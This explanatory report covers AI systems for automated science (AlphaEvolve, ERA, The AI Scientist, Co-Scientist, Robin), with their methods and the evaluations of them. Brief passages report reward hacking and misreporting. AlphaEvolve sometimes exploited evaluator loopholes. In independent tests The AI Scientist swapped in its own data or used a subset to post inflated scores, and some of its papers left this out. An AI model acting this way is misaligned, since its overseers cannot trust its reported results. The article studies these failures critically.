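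A construction for one size is less useful than a rule for every size. In what Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that must work for many sizes, and the evaluator averages its scores. They used this on Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. In this version of the problem, coordinates are whole numbers that wrap around after p − 1, where p is a prime, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction with at most

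p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. With p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the space. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the improvement is only in what comes after them.

AlphaEvolve had tested this rule on a range of primes, which doesn't prove it works for all of them. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which worked out the formula and a proof. AlphaProof, another Google system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They also found that the four-dimensional construction matched a published one except in a small part of the space. They had not given AlphaEvolve the paper describing it, though the paper may have been in the language model's training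 data.

Mathematicians took the decisive step on the related problem of Nikodym sets. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction was so complicated that Deep Think had difficulty analysing it. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and added ideas from probability, which produced a better construction that beat the previous record.

Both studies mostly involve problems where finding a good example is progress. An arrangement with more spheres proves that at least that many fit, but showing that no more can fit requires a proof about every possible arrangement, which AlphaEvolve wasn't designed to find. Georgiev and colleagues also think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Even on suitable problems, it sometimes found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions.

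### Google's data centres and chips

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors. AlphaEvolve evolved a short function that ranks the machines available for each job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the function tends to give higher scores to machines where the job would take similar shares of both resources. The score is −2.4 if the job would take 20% of each, and −4.75 if it would take 40% of the processing power and 10% of the memory.

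AlphaEvolve evaluated candidate functions in a simulator built from past records of Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues then tested the chosen function on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and Google deployed it across its data centres. Measurements after the rollout showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing capacity. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the gain was measured in real use. The function is safe to deploy because it only ranks machines that Borg has already selected as suitable.

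AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a low-level program that multiplies matrices on Google's AI chips during the training of Gemini. Large matrices must be cut into tiles, and the best tile size depends on their shape and on details of the chip. The team collected matrix shapes from real use, evolved the tiling rule on half of them, and tested it on the other half. The evaluator measured running time on the chips. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up roughly 5% of training time.

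Two other results were checked in different ways. AlphaEvolve made one version of FlashAttention, a standard component of language models, 32% faster. It tested each candidate on random inputs during the search, and human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. That gain was less impressive, because Google's existing design tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

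### Results and customers in 2026

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published an update on AlphaEvolve's first year. AlphaEvolve had improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing mistakes, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It had also raised the share of cases in which a neural network for planning electricity flow found workable solutions, from 14% to more than 88%. For Google's quantum processor, it suggested circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. In mathematics, it helped solve problems posed by Paul Erdős and improved lower bounds on Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable.

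Google was by then using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its next AI chips. AlphaEvolve also improved Spanner, Google's database, which now writes 20% less data to storage for each request. The update reports these results with much less detail about the tests than the 2025 paper gave.

AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026. According to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), customers run the evaluator on their own machines. Their software requests candidates from Google, tests them and sends back only the scores. The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%. The retailer Coolblue reduced the error in its sales forecasts by more than 5%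 in 200 iterations.

These figures come from customers whom Google chose to feature, so they can't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. Some of the descriptions also give AlphaEvolve too much credit. A laboratory at Old Dominion University says that it rediscovered a mortality formula from the 1990s with no prior knowledge of the literature. Even if the laboratory didn't supply the formula, Gemini could easily have learned it in training. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, describes the division of labour more carefully, saying that its engineers are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

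### ERA, a tree search for scientific software

Google has built a related system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), for scientists whose software can be scored against data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how ERA arranges programs in a tree, where each new program is a rewrite of the one above it. The search chooses which program to develop next by balancing high scores against less-explored branches. If one line of rewrites stops improving, the search can return to an earlier program and try another direction.

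ERA's prompts can also include research ideas from the user, from summaries of published papers, or from other AI systems. The developers refined ERA on 16 data science competitions, where it beat the best of 1,000 separate calls to the model. They then tested it on scientific problems.

One problem was to combine single-cell measurements of gene activity from different laboratories. The software has to remove technical differences between the laboratories without erasing real biological ones. To avoid overfitting to the benchmark, the team optimised ERA's programs on a separate dataset and scored them on six others, with about 1.7 million cells in total. ERA produced 87 methods, 40 of which beat every published method on the public leaderboard.

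The best one scored 14% higher than the top published method. Much of its advantage came from combining two known methods, which the search first did in its 429th attempt. The researchers confirmed this by adding the same combination to the published software by hand, which improved that too. They then had ERA try all 55 pairings of 11 methods, and 29 beat the leaderboard. ERA had also beaten the leaderboard without any research advice, using an approach similar to an existing one, so the supplied ideas improved its results but weren't essential.

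ERA also forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions across the United States for the 2024–25 season. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates the standard comparison, an ensemble of forecasts from dozens of expert teams. ERA averaged 26 and the ensemble 29 on a measure that rewards both accuracy and realistic uncertainty (lower is better). ERA chose its model for each period using only the preceding six weeks. However, ERA's test was retrospective, while the expert teams submitted their forecasts during the season.

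The ERA paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. The same day, *Gemini for Science*, by Kohli and Matias, introduced Computational Discovery, an experimental tool that combines ERA with AlphaEvolve and lets scientists test thousands of variations of their code.

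## How does The AI Scientist get from an idea to a paper, and how good are the papers?

AlphaEvolve and ERA improve programs against a score that people define in advance. The AI Scientist writes research papers, and nobody has a formula for scoring a paper. Its developers mostly used language models as judges instead, but at some important points they chose for themselves.

The AI Scientist's developers work at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, the University of British Columbia (UBC), the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford. They described the system in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026. The system does research only in machine learning, where experiments can usually run entirely on a computer.

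### The first version and its templates

The first version needed a template, a small working experiment that people had written. In *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), one example is code that trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. From there the system works in a straight line:

1. The model proposes ideas that modify the template. Each prompt includes earlier ideas, so the list grows by variation, as in evolutionary search.
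2. The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
3. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments in a row. If one crashes, Aider gets the error message and up to four more attempts.
4. The model takes notes after each experiment and uses them to plan the next.
5. The model fills in a blank conference paper section by section and searches for work to cite.
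6. A model judge reviews the result.

The model also marks each idea out of ten for interest, novelty and feasibility. Although these marks resemble the scores in an evolutionary search, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found in an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, that they had no apparent effect on later steps. The yes-or-no verdict on novelty did affect those steps.

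Each paper cost about $10 to $15 to produce. One of the better ones was about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The system proposed splitting the network into one branch for overall shape and another for fine detail, and the split reduced the error by 12.8% on one dataset. The main numbers in the paper matched the experiment's records. However, because of a coding mistake, the second branch didn't work as described, and the paper named the wrong graphics processor. It also reported a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower values are better on that measure. The developers compared the work to that of a junior researcher who can carry out an idea competently without fully understanding why it works.

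### The second version and its tree of experiments

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version's experiments were often short-sighted because each built directly on the one before. The second version arranges experiments in a tree instead of a sequence, and it needs no template. It starts from a broad topic, writes proposals that resemble abstracts while checking the literature, and then writes its own code.

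The experiments go through four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations. Each stage has its own tree search, similar to ERA's. A node in the tree is one program together with its results. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and the code, and the scaffold runs the code for up to an hour. If the program crashes, the scaffold marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a vision model (one that can interpret images) checks the plots, and the node is also marked as buggy if they have problems such as missing labels.

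To extend the tree, the scaffold sometimes picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise, GPT-4o picks a promising node based on its metrics, training behaviour and plots, and Claude writes an improved version. At the end of each stage, a model judge chooses one node to start the next. The scaffold also repeats the best experiments with different random seeds to see how much the results vary.

One run tested whether slower learning in part of a network would stop the network from using colour as a shortcut. The first program built a dataset of coloured digits. Later programs fixed a crash, balanced the data, and added photographs of faces and birds. The last stage varied details of the method, such as the length of its warm-up period.

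A reasoning model then writes the whole paper and revises it several times. The vision model checks that each caption matches its figure.

The table shows what does the selecting at each point, including the choices people made for the workshop test described below.

| What is selected | Evaluator |
|---|---|
| Ideas that seem new | Language model with a literature search |
| Ideas worth pursuing for the workshop | The authors |
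| Programs that run | The computer that runs them |
| Acceptable plots | Vision model |
| The node to develop next | Model judge, which sees the metrics and plots |
| Experiments and drafts for the workshop | The authors |
| Finished papers | The Automated Reviewer, then human reviewers |

The experiments produce numbers, such as a network's accuracy, but a model judge determines how much they count. The search can therefore handle questions that have no single score, though it lacks a fixed standard like those AlphaEvolve's users supply.

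### What the authors chose by hand

To test the second version, the team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a preprint of the *Nature* study, report how many candidates the authors chose from:

| Paper submitted | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
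| Compositional regularization | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | The same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The researchers first looked for ideas that suited the workshop and that current models could realistically carry out. They then dropped experiments that had errors or didn't test the stated hypothesis. Finally, they rejected drafts with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length. They narrowed 37 drafts down to three and did not edit the text.

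The pest detection paper needed more human help. The researchers chose real-world datasets for it, because many such datasets are not available ready to use, and changed the prompt to emphasise fields such as agriculture and public health.

The team argues that the same three papers would have existed without this filtering, along with many weaker ones and at a higher total cost. That's true, but someone would still have had to find them. Checking whether an experiment tests its hypothesis is a large part of research, and here people did the final check. UBC Computer Science's announcement, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, describes the whole process as happening "without the assistance of humans". This fairly describes how the system produced each paper, but it leaves out the team's filtering.

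The system's own reviewer might have been able to pick out the paper that the human reviewers accepted. With its usual prompt, which sets the standards of a top conference, it rejected all three papers. After the prompt was adjusted for a workshop, it accepted only that one. But a random pick would have been right a third of the time, and people had already removed the other 34 drafts.

### The workshop test

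The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invites papers about deep learning methods that disappoint in practice. Its reviewers assessed 43 papers. They knew that some came from an AI system but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any AI-generated paper. The other two papers did not score high enough to be accepted.

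The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, and about two would succeed on average. One success is slightly below the workshop's average, even after the researchers' filtering. The researchers also reviewed the papers themselves and judged one good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

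The successful paper reports a negative result. It tests whether a neural network can learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as an arithmetic expression it hasn't seen before. The network reads an expression one symbol at a time and represents each symbol as a list of numbers. The system proposed penalising large differences between the lists for neighbouring symbols, which was meant to help the network combine them. The penalty did not significantly improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

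The reviewers liked the clear account of a failed idea but wanted a better reason to expect the penalty to work. Yamada and colleagues found more serious problems when they examined the code. About 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which undermines a test of how well the network handles new expressions. Neither of the two reviews they reprint mentions the overlap. The paper also cited a 2016 textbook as the source of the type of network it used, which dates from 1997. Its description of the method was unclear too, and one reviewer thought the penalty applied to the network's internal state, when it applied to the input.

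### How reliable is the automated reviewer?

The Automated Reviewer lets the team compare far more papers than people could read. The model o4-mini reads the text of a paper and writes five separate reviews based on the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference. The same model then acts as the chair and combines the reviews into a decision.

The AI Scientist paper compares the automated reviewer's decisions with ICLR's real ones. For a human baseline, it uses a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. The second committee accepted only 99 of the 206 papers that the first had accepted.

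Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures: the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results from Lu and colleagues:

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
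| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the better test because o4-mini can't have seen the decisions in its training data. The Automated Reviewer matches humans on balanced accuracy, and Sakana AI concludes that it "matches human performance". But it accepts about half of the papers that people rejected, whereas human committees tend to make the opposite mistake and reject many good papers.

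Suppose a conference accepts 32 of 100 papers, the same rate as ICLR. Based on the 2025 figures, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 27 of those 32 and about 35 of the 68 that people rejected. More than half of the papers it accepted would be from the rejected group, so its acceptance of an AI-generated paper is weak evidence that the paper is good.

The balance also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In one ablation, an instruction to reject when in doubt reduced the share of originally rejected papers that the automated reviewer accepted from 45% to 18%, but raised the share of originally accepted papers that it rejected from 15% to 41%.

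The comparison with people is also inexact, because the human figures come from a different conference and year. In addition, ICLR's database holds the final versions of accepted papers but the original versions of rejected ones, so some of the accepted papers had benefited from reviewers' comments.

### Better models and more computing

The team used the Automated Reviewer to grade papers from versions of the system that ran on different models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5. Papers from newer models scored higher, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. With recent models, the average paper came close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

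With Claude Sonnet 4, scores also improved when the total number of experiment nodes in the last two stages increased from 4 to 32. The averages stayed between about 3.2 and 4.0 on a ten-point scale, where 4 means "borderline reject" at a conference.

Sakana AI calls the trend across models a "scaling law", which is a strong term for so little data. Each model's average comes from three or six papers, and each average in the computing test comes from six papers on three ideas. The reviewer also reads only the finished text, so some of the gain may come from better writing rather than better research. The upward trend is still believable, since newer models are better at the coding the experiments depend on.

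### Independent tests

Beel and colleagues gave the first version a practical topic, reducing the energy that recommender systems use. A third-year student spent about 15 hours writing the template. The system generated ten ideas, and the researchers added two of their own, as the system requires.

The system classified all twelve ideas as new, although they included micro-batching, a well-known training technique, and a testing method that already appeared under exactly the same name in papers on Semantic Scholar. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. In another, the system was supposed to compare four values of a setting but left it at 2 throughout. Of the seven papers it finished, four contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder text "Conclusions Here".

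The 2024 version of the automated reviewer, which used GPT-4o, rejected all seven papers but missed their most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, half of which had passed human review. This fits Lu and colleagues' own measurements from 2024, in which GPT-4o rejected about three-quarters of accepted papers until they adjusted its threshold.

Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate in a hurry. They were still impressed that a complete paper cost about $6 and took about 3.5 hours of human work, and they expected later systems to overcome the technical problems. They tested one template with one small dataset.

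The developers have since addressed the complaint about templates and conceded much of the other criticism. Yamada and colleagues advise treating the papers as hints of promising ideas rather than taking them at face value. They expect better models to fix many of the errors in code and reporting, but are less sure about scientific taste, such as knowing whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. As evidence of originality, they cite an idea from the system that a human team later pursued with better execution and published in a physics journal.

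Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how the model judge in the second version of The AI Scientist chooses between experiments. They used a newer coding model because one of the originals was no longer available. Machine learning researchers normally use validation data to choose a method and keep separate test data for a final check, because choosing by the test results makes a method look better than it is.

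The researchers gave the judge sets of five experiments whose order from best to worst was the same on every measure. The judge never chose the worst one. The researchers then reversed only the test results, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The judge then chose that experiment 49% of the time.

Luo and colleagues also created a task with random errors in 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that no legitimate method should score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. In four of 20 runs, the system reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied data with its own or used only a subset, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. They found no sign that the system had used the test labels during training. They think its feedback favours shortcuts to a high score.

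### Does the novelty check work with a newer model?

The failures that Beel and colleagues found may have occurred because GPT-4o was an old model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, repeated the novelty checks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They disguised each of 95 recent papers as a new proposal four times and put the original paper in a small collection that the check searched. They also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that were new at the time and that researchers later published at least in part.

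| Check | Disguised papers it caught | Later-published ideas it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 of 380 | 52% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 362 of 380 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent, another research system | 368 of 380 | 4% |
| ClaimNov, the authors' own method | 367 of 380 | 1.5% |

The first version's check had gone from accepting everything to rejecting half of the good ideas. But the tests differed in more than the model. Beel and colleagues' system had to find earlier work with keyword searches, whereas here the right paper was always in a collection of about 20. The second version normally gives no final verdict, so Liu and colleagues had to add one. The design of the check clearly matters, because CoI-Agent used the same model and made far fewer mistakes.

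ClaimNov splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier work. It rejected 1.5% of the ideas that were later published. When the researchers instead had the same model judge whole abstracts, it rejected 11.8% of them.

### Other systems that write papers

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted in 2025 at the main ACL conference, which is more selective than a workshop. But Zochi had more human help than The AI Scientist, since people guided its experiments and made the figures for publication.

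*MLReplicate* (2026) compared six systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist. An automated review accepted ten of their papers, five of them from Agent Laboratory, which can also work with a human researcher. It accepted none from the second version of The AI Scientist, mainly because they were poorly written.

By September 2026, *ScientistTwo* (2026) reported papers that scored higher than the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025, far above anything The AI Scientist achieved. However, the scores came from two automated reviewers. The system also started from papers that those conferences had already accepted, so it had a proven research problem to build on.

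Higher scores from automated reviewers may not mean sounder research. *FARS* (2026), a study of another automated system, recruited human experts because current automated reviewers aren't designed to catch invented citations or methods that differ from the code. Luo and colleagues asked a model to find four kinds of methodological error in AI-generated projects, half of which contained the error in question. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and records of the experiments.

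Some newer systems therefore keep a record that links each claim to its evidence. *ScientistOne* (2026) can trace numbers in its papers back to the experiment's log. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked their system's claims against its sources, code and experiments. Between 3.6% and 16.7% of the claims did not match or could not be verified, a lower rate than for any of the three systems they compared it with. The difference came mostly from having fewer unverifiable claims.

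## How do co-scientist systems rank ideas that no program can score?

In biology, a search loop often has to choose between ideas long before anyone can test them. A laboratory may need weeks to find out whether a drug prevents scarring in liver tissue, while a program can check a circle packing in a fraction of a second. Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin therefore use a language model to compare hypotheses two at a time. A formula turns the wins and losses into a ranking, and scientists test a few of the ideas near the top.

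Google first described Co-Scientist in a preprint in February 2025. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, followed with Robin three months later, and *Nature* published papers on both systems in May 2026.

### Six agents and a queue

A scientist starts Co-Scientist by describing a research goal in plain language and adding any useful background papers or constraints. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the *Nature* paper, describes six specialised agents. They all run on Gemini but have different prompts and tools.

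| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Generation | Searches the literature and proposes hypotheses |
| Proximity | Groups similar hypotheses, to keep the collection varied |
| Reflection | Reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty |
| Ranking | Runs a tournament between hypotheses |
| Evolution | Refines and combines the leading hypotheses |
| Meta-review | Summarises what the reviews and debates have in common, and writes the final report |

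This is evolutionary search with paragraphs of prose in place of programs. The evolution agent enters each revision as a new hypothesis and keeps the original, so a bad revision can replace a good idea only by beating it in the tournament. The meta-review agent's summaries go into the other agents' prompts. If reviewers keep objecting that proposals ignore a drug's side effects, the next proposals can address this, although the model itself has not changed.

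A supervisor agent divides the goal into small tasks, such as writing a hypothesis, reviewing one or running a match, and puts them in a queue. Many copies of the model take tasks from the queue in parallel, without waiting for a whole round to finish. Extra computing therefore produces more hypotheses, reviews and matches. Google DeepMind uses most of it to check hypotheses against published papers and databases of molecules and proteins. These checks can catch a false statement about a known protein but can't show how an untested drug will behave.

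### One match in the tournament

The AI Scientist's reviewer gives each idea a score. Choosing the better of two ideas is easier because the judge doesn't need a fixed standard for a seven out of ten. Co-Scientist's ranking agent reads two hypotheses and their reviews, then picks the better one. For highly rated hypotheses, it first simulates a debate between scientists over several turns, while weaker ones get a single quick comparison.

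Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses, as in chess. Newcomers start at 1,200. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the formula gives A an expected score of

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

which is the predicted chance that A wins. After the match, A's new rating is

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

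Suppose A has a rating of 1,300 and B is a newcomer with 1,200. A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. With K = 32, a common value in chess, if A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, and B loses the same number. If B wins, 20.5 points move from A to B. An upset changes the ratings more because it is stronger evidence that they were wrong.

The ratings let Co-Scientist order a large collection without comparing every pair. They also tell the evolution agent which hypotheses to build on.

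### What a rating measures

The formula uses only the judge's verdicts. If the judge favors confident writing and picks a boldly worded proposal over an equally sound but cautious one three times out of four, their ratings will settle about 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25), or 191 points, apart. More matches would measure that gap more precisely, but they wouldn't make the bold proposal any more likely to be true.

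The same model, Gemini, writes the hypotheses, reviews them and judges the matches. If it has learned something false about a protein, it may propose an idea based on the error, approve it in review and pick it as the winner of a debate. Literature searches can catch the error only if someone has published the correct fact.

Google's most direct evidence that ratings track correctness comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Co-Scientist produced many answers to each question and ran its usual tournament on them. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. But GPQA questions have known answers, and a model that can work out an answer can usually recognise it in a debate. On an open research question, the judge has to rely more on what sounds plausible.

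Google also found that the ratings of Co-Scientist's proposals kept rising as it used more computing on a goal. This is weaker evidence, because it shows improvement only by the system's own ratings. Human experts somewhat preferred Co-Scientist's proposals to those of ordinary models, but they compared proposals for only 11 research goals.

Laboratory experiments are a better test because nature supplies the verdict. Google reported three, and people had a different part in each:

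| Test | Who chose the question | Who chose what to test | Who ran the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for leukaemia | Google and its medical partners | Cancer specialists, from Co-Scientist's proposals | Google's partners |
| Targets for liver fibrosis | A Stanford laboratory | The laboratory, following Co-Scientist's suggestions | The same laboratory |
| Gene transfer between bacteria | A group at Imperial College London | Nobody, because the group already had the answer | The same group, beforehand |

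Google designed Co-Scientist for all the sciences but has so far tested it mainly in biomedicine, according to Nature Asia.

### Drugs for leukaemia

Acute myeloid leukaemia is an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Google asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat it, and specialists picked five of its suggestions to test on lab-grown leukaemia cells. Three of the five worked: binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin.

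The usual measure in such tests is the IC50, the concentration of a drug that cuts cell survival by half. Binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug, had an IC50 as low as 7 nanomolar, well within the range that patients' blood can reach. It was also a fairly obvious candidate, because it blocks a growth signal that many leukaemias depend on.

Google then made the task harder by asking for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. The specialists chose three, and one, KIRA6, killed cells in all three cell lines tested.

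Hit rates of three in five and one in three are hard to interpret. Specialists had removed the suggestions they found unpromising, so they deserve some of the credit. To show that the tournament helped, the laboratory would also have had to test lower-ranked drugs. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish without being useful medicines. One example is cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that its manufacturer withdrew in 2001 after patients died from muscle damage.

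### Targets for liver fibrosis

The liver study had a clearer comparison. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue that follows long-term liver damage. They asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes (chemical changes that switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence), so they had already chosen the disease and the kind of mechanism.

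Co-Scientist suggested blocking three protein targets: histone deacetylases (HDACs), DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the work, read the literature and chose two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

The team tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. They had engineered the cells to glow when they produced collagen, the main component of scar tissue. The researchers added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, a signalling protein that triggers fibrosis in the organoids, then tracked the glow and the number of surviving cells under a microscope.

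| Target | Who suggested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Blocked fibrosis without harming the cells |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | Blocked fibrosis with all three drugs tested, without harming the cells |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | No reduction in fibrosis, and toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No reduction in fibrosis |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No reduction in fibrosis |

Five targets give only weak evidence that Co-Scientist chose better, though two of its three suggestions succeeded and neither of the other two targets did. If the two successes had fallen at random among the five, both would have been among Co-Scientist's suggestions 30% of the time. The comparison also involves only one scientist's choices.

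The result also depends on the test. Peltz chose EZH2 partly because drugs that block it had reduced fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment. Either the mice were a poor guide to human tissue, as the team says of animal models in general, or the organoids miss something. They lack immune cells, for instance, which play a large part in many liver diseases. The team also added the drugs at the same time as the TGFβ, so the experiment shows that they can prevent scarring, but most patients already have scars when they see a doctor.

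The biology is convincing within those limits. The HDAC drug was vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment. TGFβ had changed how accessible the DNA was around 636 genes. Vorinostat reduced the number of these changes by 91%, and the BRD4 drug reduced it by 43%. Co-Scientist's advice on methods was sound but not surprising. It recommended two standard techniques, the one used to measure these changes and single-cell RNA sequencing, which the team carried out on 613,826 cells.

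Guan and colleagues say such systems should augment scientists' reasoning rather than replace it. People at Stanford produced the experimental data and analyzed it with Google employees.

### Genes that move between bacteria

The third test used a question whose answer the researchers already knew. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College study stretches of DNA that move between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to the next bacterium it infects. The stretches of DNA in this study, called cf-PICIs, can build their own heads but not their own tails.

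A tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, yet nearly identical cf-PICIs had turned up in quite different species. After years of work, the group had found that this happens because the heads can join with tails from many different phages, and each kind of tail gives them access to different hosts.

Before publishing this, the researchers gave Co-Scientist a short description of the problem and some relevant papers, and asked it for an explanation. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed.

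The result was unpublished, so Gemini couldn't have succeeded by memorising it. The tournament also ranked the correct idea first, which is some evidence that it can rank ideas well. But this was a single question, written by people who already had the answer. They knew which facts were relevant, and choosing those facts is a good part of solving a problem like this. Co-Scientist's two days also aren't comparable to the group's years of work, most of which went into experiments that Co-Scientist didn't have to do.

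### Robin adds the data analysis

Co-Scientist's part in these tests was to propose hypotheses and suggest how to examine them. Robin also analyses the results and uses them to propose the next experiment. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe a system that needs only the name of a disease to begin:

1. Robin writes general questions about the disease, and a literature agent called Crow answers them.
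2. Robin proposes ten mechanisms that could cause the disease. Crow writes a report on how to test drugs against each one in cells.
3. A model judge compares the reports in pairs, and Robin adopts the winner.
4. Robin proposes 30 drugs for that test. A second literature agent, Falcon, writes a longer report on each, and the judge ranks them.
5. People run the experiment and upload the data.
6. A third agent, Finch, analyses the data by writing and running code.
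7. Robin uses the findings to suggest follow-up experiments and a new list of drugs.

The cycle ends when a person is satisfied with a drug.

OpenAI's o4-mini writes the hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges them. Using models from two companies may make the judge less likely to share the writer's mistakes, though both were presumably trained on much of the same literature.

With ten mechanisms the judge compares all 45 possible pairs. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, so it compares 300 chosen at random, which gives each drug 20 matches on average. Robin then gives every hypothesis a strength s such that the chance of i beating j is

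s_i / (s_i + s_j)

This is the Elo formula in another form, with s equal to 10^(R/400). Elo adjusts the ratings after every match, whereas Robin fits all the strengths together at the end, so the order of the matches doesn't matter.

FutureHouse tried to make the judge agree with experts. Specialists compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten then appeared in the experts' top ten, compared with an expected overlap of 3.3 between two random selections of ten from 30.

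When shown the same pair twice, the experts made the same choice only 61% of the time, and chance would give 50%, so matching their preferences is a modest achievement. The judge repeated its choice 88% of the time, which makes its ranking more stable, but Ghareeb and colleagues didn't test whether higher-ranked drugs work better.

### Robin and macular degeneration

The researchers applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) is a layer behind the eye's light-sensitive cells that swallows and breaks down their worn-out parts. This process, called phagocytosis, weakens with age and is weaker still in people with the disease. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed looking for drugs that strengthen phagocytosis.

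The researchers tested the top five drugs in the ranking. They treated a line of human RPE cells with each one for an hour, added particles that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and waited three hours. A flow cytometer, which measures the light from cells one at a time, showed how much the cells had taken up. Y-27632 stood out. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton.

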